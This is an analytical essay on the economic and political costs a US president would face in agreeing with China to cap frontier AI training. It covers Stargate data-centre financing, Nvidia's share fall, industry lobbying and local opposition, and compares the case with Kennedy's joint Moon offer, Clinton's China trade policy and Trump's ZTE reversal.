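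The New Mexico site is the most troubled. In March the state's land office blocked a pipeline meant to supply the site with natural gas. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports in *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* ("The $500 billion Stargate AI megaproject is stuck") that Oracle has since sent the developers a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from payments when events outside its control delay a project. Construction continues, and in September Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) still gave the end of 2028 as the likely date for the site to reach full size.

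It is also unclear how much of this belongs to the joint venture that the partners announced. *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, a summary of reports from March by the aggregator Particle.news, says the venture had no staff and had not broken ground. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI gets its data centres through separate contracts with Oracle, SoftBank and various developers, and the name "Stargate" is now used for all of them.

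The planned sites may cost less than the $500 billion pledged. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates the cost of the Milam County site at $32.5 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of planned power. At that rate, nine gigawatts would cost about $245 billion, roughly half the pledge. This is a rough calculation, since costs differ between sites, but it suggests the partners would need many more projects to spend what they announced.

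### Pledges, contracts and spending

Some of the investment totals Trump has announced overlap. In December 2024 he announced that SoftBank would invest $100 billion in the United States. Axios reported that SoftBank's share of Stargate was part of that promise, so adding the two figures would count some money twice. In January 2025 Trump announced that Damac, a property company from the United Arab Emirates, would spend $20 billion on data centres, according to The Washington Times (2025).

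Companies can announce data centres before they have secured everything needed to build them. SpaceX says it will spend more than $74 billion on two campuses, one in Cochise County, Arizona, and one at Starbase, Texas. SpaceX still needs a county permit, a power contract and a favourable vote on local taxes, and both sites face public votes on 9 December, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026).

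A signed contract is a stronger commitment. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a data-centre campus that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own at a former uranium plant in Ohio. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that Nvidia agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion to make up any loss in value. But the first 0.8 gigawatts will not be ready until 2028, and construction is due to last until 2032.

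The largest sums come from companies that don't need a joint venture. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Stargate's $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, would be $125 billion a year, about a sixth of the four companies' total. Their $725 billion includes some warehouses and other equipment unrelated to AI, and some of it is for projects outside the United States. But most of it goes on data centres and chips, and the companies would probably keep spending whatever the president said about winning the AI race.

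Shareholders may force the companies to cut spending before a president does. Autumn quarterly results from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta showed investors "losing patience" with AI spending, especially where it had turned cash flows negative, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. If spending was going to fall anyway, a president who signed a limit just before the slump would be blamed for it. Signing one afterwards would do less damage because spending would already have fallen.

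### How a limit would reach voters

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that any company could use to train one model. Investors would have to estimate how much revenue OpenAI and its rivals would lose if future models improved more slowly. If they expected a large loss, shares in the laboratories' suppliers would fall the same day, long before any company laid off workers.

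Debt would spread the losses further. By March Oracle had reportedly borrowed more than $100 billion for its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it took in. In November it raised another $20 billion, half by selling shares and half by borrowing, and said its contract with OpenAI was now fully funded. Oracle has the money to build, but it still relies on OpenAI to pay for what it builds. Higdon's column in Random Lengths News cites a projection that OpenAI will have used up $115 billion by the end of 2029, so OpenAI needs either fast growth or new investors. If a limit discouraged both, Oracle would be left with debts on buildings whose main customer could not pay. Lenders already have doubts about the New Mexico site, where a loan of about $18 billion reportedly trades below its face value.

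Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio would pass losses on in a similar way. If OpenAI left because a limit had made the campus unnecessary, Nvidia might have to pay SB Energy billions of dollars. Nvidia's shares are in almost every American index fund, so people saving for retirement would bear part of the loss.

Construction workers would suffer sooner and more visibly. OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. That ratio is typical of data centres, which need many people to build and few to run. A president who stopped a project halfway would therefore eliminate far more jobs than one who limited the use of a finished building.

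Electricity companies have also planned around these customers. SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant for the Ohio campus and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. If the campus closed or never filled up, the plant's electricity would need other buyers. Local households might then get cheaper electricity. But where a utility has built lines or plants for a data centre, regulators may let it recover the cost from its remaining customers.

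Local governments would lose tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general budget from them and has used the money to keep homeowners' taxes down. A place with one unfinished campus depends much less on data-centre taxes, unless it has already borrowed against the expected revenue. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so they would lose less.

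### How much of the economy depends on AI

Economists disagree widely about how much American growth comes from AI investment. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was equal to 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 per cent of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment. Soon afterwards Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

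Imports explain much of the gap. If a company pays $100 million for servers and $80 million goes to factories in Taiwan, national accounts record $100 million of investment but subtract $80 million of imports, so American output rises by only $20 million. Furman's figure counts the full $100 million, while Hatzius stresses that much of the benefit goes to Taiwan and South Korea. Furman added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries, perhaps enough to replace half of the lost growth.

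These estimates describe 2025, and companies have since raised their spending sharply. The contribution has probably grown, but so have imports. If Hatzius is right, a president who agreed to a limit would do less direct harm to American output than the size of the investment suggests, because foreign factories would lose many of the orders.

He would still have to worry about share prices. About six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through retirement accounts, according to Gallup, though the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the value. Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second-ranking official, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. Her estimate was for a fall in the whole stock market, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what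 a training cap would do.

The S&P 500's loss of $5.5 trillion in the autumn of 2026 is a more moderate example. Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by two to five cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If American households had borne the entire loss and it had lasted, they would have spent $110 billion to $275 billion less a year, or about 0.3 to 0.9 per cent of the US economy. The true effect would be smaller, because foreigners own part of the index. A fall of that size would slow growth noticeably but need not cause a recession, unless it also made lenders stop lending.

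Federal Reserve officials worry about that. Nearly all of the 19 who attended its October meeting mentioned what might happen if AI investments disappointed, and they singled out the industry's "complex and opaque financing structures". *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*, a New York Times report by Romm, Ember and Smith, adds that investors whom the Fed surveyed saw AI as the biggest threat to financial stability. It also cites estimates that companies and investors could put as much as $10.3 trillion into AI between 2025 and 2032. More of that money will be at risk the longer a president waits to agree to a limit.

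### A cap on training and a halt to construction

A cap on the largest training runs would leave most uses of a data centre legal. Companies could still train smaller models and run finished models for customers, which is called inference. The first two buildings in Abilene did both training and inference. When OpenAI decided not to expand there, Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next door, so the land did not go unused. But that was during a boom, and Microsoft was free to use the chips as it liked, which it would not be under a cap.

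A cap would hurt the very large campuses most. Cleanview says OpenAI wanted sites with 20 to 40 times the computing power of an ordinary data centre, all connected in one place, because it expected larger training runs to produce better models. To open them quickly, its partners built their own gas plants. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its buildings and gas plants at $19.2 billion a gigawatt, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. Under a cap, companies would have less reason to pay so much for speed and scale.

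The effect of a cap on training runs would depend heavily on its level. If it allowed runs several times larger than any so far, companies could use all the data centres now under construction. If it froze runs at their present size, laboratories might use the spare chips to run existing models for longer on each problem. Nobody knows whether customers would pay enough for that to replace the revenue investors expect from better models.

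A halt to construction would harm many more people, because it would stop projects regardless of what the data centres were for.

| Group | Cap on the largest training runs | Halt to construction |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Slower improvement, but lower costs | Too few chips to serve new customers |
| Oracle, SoftBank and other builders | Lower rents if demand weakens | Debts on unfinished buildings |
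| Nvidia | Uncertain, since inference also needs chips | Immediate loss of orders |
| Construction workers | Few immediate losses | Immediate job losses |
| Residents who oppose a local site | Little change | Relief |

If a president announced talks with China about "limiting AI", investors might fear a halt and drive share prices down before they knew which measure he meant. He would therefore need to say from the start that companies could finish their data centres and run existing models in them.

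### Trump and the fall in Nvidia's shares

The scandal that briefly removed Jensen Huang from Nvidia is the best recent evidence of how a president reacts to a large fall in AI shares. Nvidia's shares closed at $173.73 on 11 November, the day before he resigned, and had fallen to about $128 by 20 November. The company lost $1.04 trillion in value, or roughly a quarter. The Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's *Nvidia лишилась триллиона долларов после ухода Хуанга* ("Nvidia lost a trillion dollars after Huang's departure") takes these figures from Business Insider. Higdon, who gives a fall of nearly 40 per cent, is probably measuring from an earlier date.

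Trump at first suggested that Tim Cook, formerly of Apple, should run Nvidia. As the shares fell, he began to demand Huang's return, and he later said he had persuaded the board himself. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) quotes him as saying that persuading the board was much easier once the stock started "dropping forty, fifty percent". When CNBC asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more.

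He had reacted to markets before. Romm and colleagues write that he softened his tariffs when investors became alarmed, and claimed progress in talks with Iran when the war pushed share prices down.

If he behaved the same way after signing a limit on AI, he might weaken it within days of a stock market crash. Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt any American promise that had not yet remained in place through a week of falling share prices.

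But the episode is a poor guide to how far a limit would make shares fall, because part of the trouble was specific to Nvidia. According to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*, its rivals AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 4 per cent on the day Huang resigned because investors thought they might win business from Nvidia. A cap on training would apply to every chipmaker's customers, so rivals might not gain in the same way.

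Huang's departure also explains only some of the decline. Judging by published prices, Nvidia's shares had already fallen about a fifth from their October peak before the affair became public. They closed only 4.3 per cent lower on the day he resigned. Most of the trillion dollars was lost over the next six trading days, when Nvidia published its results, the board refused to take him back and technology shares fell generally. His return mattered a great deal. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit* reports that the shares then rose 31 per cent in a day to $165.05. That was almost exactly their closing price on the day he left.

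The scandal had no direct effect on demand for AI either. One analyst told CBS News (*Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value*) that customers bought Nvidia's computing power and software, which would not disappear with its chief executive. A limit might reduce what those customers wanted to buy. If it did, calling the board would not reverse the drop, and Trump would have to choose between supporting the share price and keeping his own agreement.

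Trump was close to Huang and owned between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares at the end of August, according to a Washington Post analysis that Higdon cites. A successor without those ties would still fear a crash but would have fewer personal reasons to prevent one, and so might choose differently.

### Whether the companies would fight a limit

Some AI companies have asked for a slower pace. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for external evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk also endorsed the essay. Higdon reports that Microsoft announced strict limits on its future models.

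AI companies that say they support regulation have a commercial reason to mean it. Each laboratory spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do, so a limit on all of them would let each spend less without falling behind. It might also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Higdon mentions a more cynical theory, that companies embraced regulation because they had privately given up on building AI that matches human intelligence. His main evidence is that Altman had admitted being "pretty wrong" about AI's effects on the economy, which is weak support for a claim about a whole industry.

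Their support for an agreement with China is less certain. Amodei warned in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He might support a freeze that kept American laboratories ahead but reject a cap that set the same limit for both countries. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and new shareholders would have paid a price based on expected growth, which a cap might reduce.

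Companies have also worked privately against binding rules. Higdon cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang successfully lobbied Trump against new federal regulation. Musk also joined the pressure campaign that delayed Trump's order on voluntary testing in May. Four months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. He may have changed his mind since May, but a president should not treat a supportive post as a promise to accept inspectors.

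The industry's campaign money was divided too. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Groups that favour regulation nevertheless outspent the industry's groups in the midterms. By ynet's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, far less than Leading the Future had raised, so the fund either kept much of its money or spent it in ways the count left out. It could still spend heavily against a president's party in 2028.

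Nvidia has more reason to fight a limit than the laboratories do. It sells chips to all of them, so it gains nothing when they agree to spend less. It has also invested about $100 billion in AI companies, by Higdon's account, and has guaranteed the Ohio lease. If a limit hurt its customers, Nvidia would lose sales and money on its investments, and might have to pay out on the guarantee. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia was already looking for Democratic lobbyists before Huang testified to Congress in December. Oracle and SoftBank, which have borrowed to build for OpenAI, would probably oppose a limit too.

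Other businesses might support the president. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. A president could try to split the industry by capping only the largest training runs and promising faster permits for data centres that serve customers. Laboratories that wanted lower costs might accept this approach, which would also be less of a threat to Nvidia.

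### Towns that would welcome a cancellation

Many people who live near a proposed data centre would be better off if it were not built. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. In New Mexico, objections to pollution and water use led the developers to replace their planned gas turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, though these also need gas. At least six of the seven Stargate sites use cooling systems that do not evaporate water, which Epoch AI says will probably make them more expensive.

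Companies know they are unpopular. Just before the midterms, OpenAI was considering calling its data centres "compute campuses" (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*). The idea came too late to affect that month's local ballot measures, nearly all of which went against data centres.

Two of the seven sites are in Michigan and Wisconsin, which Trump won narrowly in 2024. A president who halted construction there would please neighbours worried about noise and electricity bills, but anger electricians and builders who had expected years of work. It is hard to predict which group would decide more votes. People usually care more about losing a job than about being spared a nuisance, but the neighbours may outnumber the workers.

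A training cap would do little for a data centre's neighbours, since companies could still build it to serve customers. A halt would give the neighbours what they want but also do the most damage to shares, loans and jobs. To win their votes without a halt, a president would have to offer them something local alongside the agreement with China.

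## Earlier presidents who softened a contest with a rival

No president has signed an agreement with China to limit AI, so the closest evidence of what a president would lose by doing so comes from those who promised to press some other contest and then eased off. John F. Kennedy promised to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, then proposed going there together. Bill Clinton made China's trade status depend on its human rights record, then dropped the condition a year later. Donald Trump rescued a Chinese company that his own officials had punished. Members of Congress objected each time, but they passed a law restricting the president's plan only in Kennedy's case.

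### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He felt great pressure to "catch up to and overtake" the Soviet Union, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. At Rice University in September 1962, he called the Moon landing a challenge "which we intend to win".

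Kennedy had been privately willing to share the Moon project from the start. Within two weeks of his speech to Congress, he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at a summit in Vienna and suggested a joint mission. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", and finally insisted on disarmament first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). The American public heard nothing about this for more than two years.

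Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. In a passage reproduced in NASA's chronology *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1963* (2023), he raised the possibility of "a joint expedition to the moon" and asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition". He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union explore the idea but did not propose a programme.

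Kennedy said he made the offer because two separate expeditions would duplicate an immense amount of research, construction and spending. In The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, John Logsdon connects it to Kennedy's search for better relations with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, suspected in early 1964 that delays and budget trouble in the Apollo programme had also played a part. Giles Alston, who wrote a thesis on the subject in 1989, doubted that they had, reasoning that a president worried about Congress would have consulted it first.

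Kennedy had not consulted it. James Webb, the head of NASA, accepted the plan but worried about the lack of warning. Albert Thomas, a Texas Democrat whose subcommittee controlled NASA's money, wrote to Kennedy the next day to ask whether he still wanted a strong space programme. Kennedy replied that the national effort and the readiness to cooperate were "mutually supporting elements of a single policy", because American strength allowed him to make the offer without appearing weak. Olin Teague, another Texas Democrat who had written to Kennedy, received a copy of this reply. He told his staff he would rather cooperate with a rattlesnake, and he predicted that the offer was "bound to hurt" NASA's chances of getting its full budget.

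Some contractors disliked any suggestion of a slower pace. Harrison Storms, who ran the North American Aviation division building the Apollo spacecraft, argued that delay would raise the cost, because the most capable people would leave first and the company might still need as many staff. By then the government had placed almost $5 billion in prime contracts, according to a newspaper editorial that NASA quotes.

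But Apollo had also lost some support before Kennedy spoke. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, describes a growing number of scientists who thought the landing would bring no real benefit. The columnist Walter Lippmann welcomed the offer as an honourable way out of a mistaken deadline.

On 10 October the House approved $5.1 billion for NASA, $612 million less than Kennedy had requested. The vote was 302 to 32, according to *Moon Shot* (1963), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. Kennedy's speech could explain at most $251 million of the cut, because on 28 August, three weeks before the speech, Congress had passed a bill that capped NASA's spending at $5.35 billion, about $361 million below the request. Thomas denied that the speech explained even the $251 million, saying that members wanted a tax cut and had found NASA a good place to save.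 Apollo may have been in more danger than the final figure suggests, since Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting the budget to $4.2 billion, according to The Space Review.

The House also attached an amendment about joint flights. The Chicago Tribune (1963) reported that the amendment banned using NASA's money for a landing with communist countries, while NASA's chronology describes a requirement for Senate approval. *President Kennedy Presides at NASA Ceremony*, a post on the blog Real Time 1960s, gives the vote as 125 to 110 without naming a source. The final law barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint manned landing with any country, communist or not, "without consent of the Congress".

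Kennedy went on with the plan despite the House vote. On 12 November he signed National Security Action Memorandum 271 (CIA, *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)*, 1963). He put Webb in charge of developing proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings, and asked for an interim report by 15 December. Kennedy was assassinated ten days after signing the memorandum.

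Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, signed the spending bill on 19 December. In the *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, Johnson (1963) complained that the restriction reduced his flexibility and might make other countries doubt that the United States was willing to cooperate. He conceded that it would have no practical effect that year, because no joint landing was expected. A veto would have held up money for NASA and many other agencies over a point of principle. In a March 1964 memorandum, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1964), Johnson endorsed the report that Kennedy had ordered, but no joint landing followed.

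The Soviet government never accepted the offer. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good". But the Soviet press did not mention the Moon proposal for eight days, and then a magazine commentator called it "somewhat premature". On 9 October Kennedy said he had seen no sign of Soviet interest in the kind of relationship the proposal required. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been receptive, but that the idea died with Kennedy, partly because the Soviet missile forces opposed it. In August 1964 the Soviet Union made its own Moon landing a national priority.

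The only measurable damage to Kennedy was thus a budget cut that may have had other causes and a restriction on a flight that nobody had planned. His approval rating in Gallup polls stayed in the high fifties that autumn. Nobody can know the full damage, because he never had to defend an actual agreement that put Soviet engineers in American factories and let Soviet astronauts share the credit. His death also turned Apollo into a memorial to him, which protected it from deep cuts for several years.

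### Clinton and China's trade status

When Clinton accepted the Democratic nomination in 1992, he promised an America that would not "coddle tyrants, from Baghdad to Beijing". He was attacking President George H. W. Bush for staying on good terms with China after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Democrats in Congress wanted to use trade to punish China. Under a 1974 law, China kept its normal tariff rates, then called most-favoured-nation status, only if the president renewed them every year. Congress twice passed bills to attach human rights conditions to the renewal, but Bush vetoed both and the Senate failed to override him.

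Clinton imposed conditions himself in Executive Order 12850, signed on 28 May 1993. He renewed China's trade status for a year, but told his Secretary of State not to recommend another renewal unless it would promote free emigration and China was keeping an agreement on goods made by prisoners. China also had to make "overall, significant progress" in five other areas, including the release of political prisoners and the protection of Tibet's culture. Congressional Democrats who had been preparing a bill accepted the order instead.

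Companies that traded with China spent the following year trying to end the link. In May 1994 nearly 800 businesses and trade associations signed a letter urging Clinton to renew China's trade status. His economic advisers largely agreed. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had visited Beijing that March to press for progress. The authorities detained dissidents around the time of his trip, and Chinese leaders told him they would not accept American ideas of human rights.

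On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed China's trade status and stopped tying it to human rights. He admitted that China had not made significant progress in all the areas he had listed, but said that the United States had reached "the end of the usefulness of that policy". He argued that more contact with China would do more for human rights, and that the United States needed Chinese help over North Korea's nuclear programme. He also cited the $8 billion of American exports to China and the jobs they supported. Clinton could drop the conditions that China had failed to meet because he had added them himself, and the 1974 law required only a finding about emigration. He kept the sanctions imposed after Tiananmen and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

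Human rights groups, trade unions and leading members of Clinton's own party protested against his policy. George Mitchell, who led the Senate's Democrats, and Representative Nancy Pelosi backed a bill that would have raised tariffs on goods from the Chinese army and some state companies. On 9 August the House voted 280 to 152 to replace Pelosi's text with one that endorsed Clinton's policy. The same day it voted 356 to 75 against a resolution to end China's normal tariffs altogether.

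The chamber thus let Clinton do what Bush had done, though it had voted to override Bush on much the same question two years earlier. Some Democrats presumably did not want to defeat their own president, and the business campaign gave members of both parties a reason to agree with him. China's economy had also grown quickly in those two years, so there was more trade to lose.

Clinton appears to have suffered no lasting loss. His approval rating fell during the summer of 1994 and Democrats lost both chambers of Congress in November, but voters were mainly judging his failed health-care plan, taxes and crime. He won re-election in 1996, and Congress made China's normal tariff rates permanent in 2000. China had released a few prominent dissidents before Clinton dropped his trade threat and had less reason to release others afterward. Chinese leaders had also learned that an American president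 might drop such a threat once American companies had enough to lose.

### Trump and ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. It agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion and to discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining those employees and had paid many of them their full bonuses. The department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips and software, and it stopped most of its operations within a month.

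Trump had promised throughout his 2016 campaign to be tougher on China than his predecessors, but he had made no personal pledge about ZTE. On 13 May 2018 he announced on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get the company "back into business, fast", saying that China had lost too many jobs. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, wrote in a memoir that Xi had asked for this by telephone and said he would owe Trump a favour. The next day Trump also justified the decision by saying that ZTE bought many parts from American companies and that the move was part of a larger trade negotiation.

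The department announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE would pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors for ten years. The terms were severe, but they let the company survive.

Senators from both parties thought Trump had traded away a law-enforcement decision. The Republicans Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen backed an amendment to restore the ban. They attached it to the annual defence bill, which the Senate passed on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. The House had passed its own version of the bill with a weaker measure that only stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment.

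The two chambers then had to agree on one text, and the White House used that month to lobby Republicans. ZTE paid its fine and put the rest of the settlement money into escrow, and on 13 July the Commerce Department lifted the ban. Restoring it would now have meant shutting down a company that had just paid to survive. A week later the negotiators dropped the Senate's amendment and kept the ban on federal purchases. Republicans controlled both chambers, and few of them wanted to endanger a defence bill or fight their own president over a settlement he had already carried out. Rubio complained but could not change the outcome.

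Trump's party lost the House that November and gained seats in the Senate, after a campaign mainly about health care and immigration in which ZTE played no visible part. There is also little sign that Xi delivered his side of the bargain. The United States and China began imposing tariffs on each other's goods on 6 July. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion takeover of a Dutch company because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

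### How the cases compare

These three cases help show what gave the critics their strength, but they cannot show how often presidents get away with a change of course. They are well-known episodes, not a random sample, and presidents who expected severe punishment may never have tried. Even a random sample of three would prove little. If 63 per cent of all such reversals ruined the president responsible, there would still be about one chance in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05) of drawing three that did not.

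| | Kennedy, 1963 | Clinton, 1994 | Trump, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the commitment his own? | Yes, made before Congress | Yes, in a campaign and an order | Partly: a general promise, and a penalty by his officials |
| Did business gain or lose? | Contractors feared a slower programme | Exporters and importers gained | ZTE's American suppliers gained |
| Did Congress use a must-pass bill? | Yes, and the restriction became law | No, and separate measures failed | Yes, but negotiators removed the amendment |
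| Did the rival reciprocate? | No | A few releases beforehand | Not visibly |
| Measurable loss | At most $251 million of NASA's budget | None that can be separated from other causes | None that can be separated from other causes |

Audience-cost theory would predict the heaviest punishment for Clinton, who set out his conditions in writing and then admitted that China had not met them all. He escaped it, perhaps because he could say that he had tried the policy for a year and it had not worked. A president who wanted to limit AI could make a similar argument if the race had not produced a specific result, such as a lead large enough to make the country feel safe. But all three presidents changed policies that they or their own officials had set, so their cases are not evidence about a successor who inherits the race policy.

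These cases differ from a limit on frontier AI mainly in who stood to profit. Clinton and Trump both made decisions that favoured commercial interests. Their critics had to defeat companies as well as a president, and members of Congress who disliked the decision could tell themselves that it protected jobs at home. The decisions since 2025 to sell Nvidia's chips to China also favoured commercial interests, but a limit on frontier AI might put chipmakers and data-centre builders on the critics' side.

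Kennedy's offer is a closer parallel to the AI race, because Apollo's contractors had hired staff and equipped factories for a race. But the contractors depended on public money, and Congress could cut their work by passing a smaller budget. AI companies raise most of their money privately. Some have also asked for a slower pace, which would give a president commercial allies that Kennedy lacked.

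Kennedy's critics succeeded with a must-pass bill partly because nobody had much reason to stop them, since no joint flight was under way and no company was waiting to be paid for one. Trump's critics faced hard lobbying from the White House, and ZTE completed its settlement before Congress had finished its bill. The current attempt to put chip controls into the fiscal 2027 defence bill is stronger than the ZTE amendment was, because Republican leaders in both chambers support it.

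A president could not protect an AI agreement from Congress by completing it quickly, as Trump did with the ZTE deal. Inspectors would have to visit data centres for years, and Congress could refuse to pay them in any annual spending bill. Since 2011, spending laws have barred NASA from funding direct cooperation with China unless it meets strict conditions. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from sharing test results with Chinese officials or admitting them to an American site.

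China gave Clinton and Trump little in return, but this did them little harm because American companies could sell their goods anyway. An AI limit would be worth far less if China did not keep to it. Frye raised a similar danger in 1964, writing that Soviet leaders might use talks to delay Apollo while pressing on with their own moon landing. He thought this unlikely, but noted that American analysts knew very little about the Soviet programme, while Soviet readers could learn a good deal about Apollo from trade magazines.

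Kennedy did win approval for one mutual limit that autumn. On 24 September, four days after his speech at the United Nations, the Senate voted 80 to 19 for the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. His administration had assured senators that it would keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume the banned tests and get better at detecting Soviet tests. A president seeking a cap on AI training could similarly promise to keep the chip controls and the computing power that would let American companies catch up if China cheated.

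The treaty was easier to defend than a training cap would be. The United States could detect most of the banned tests from outside Soviet territory, whereas a training cap would probably require inspectors inside Chinese data centres. The weapons laboratories also kept their work, because the government moved the tests underground and kept paying for them. AI companies would want to know who would compensate them for the models they could no longer train.
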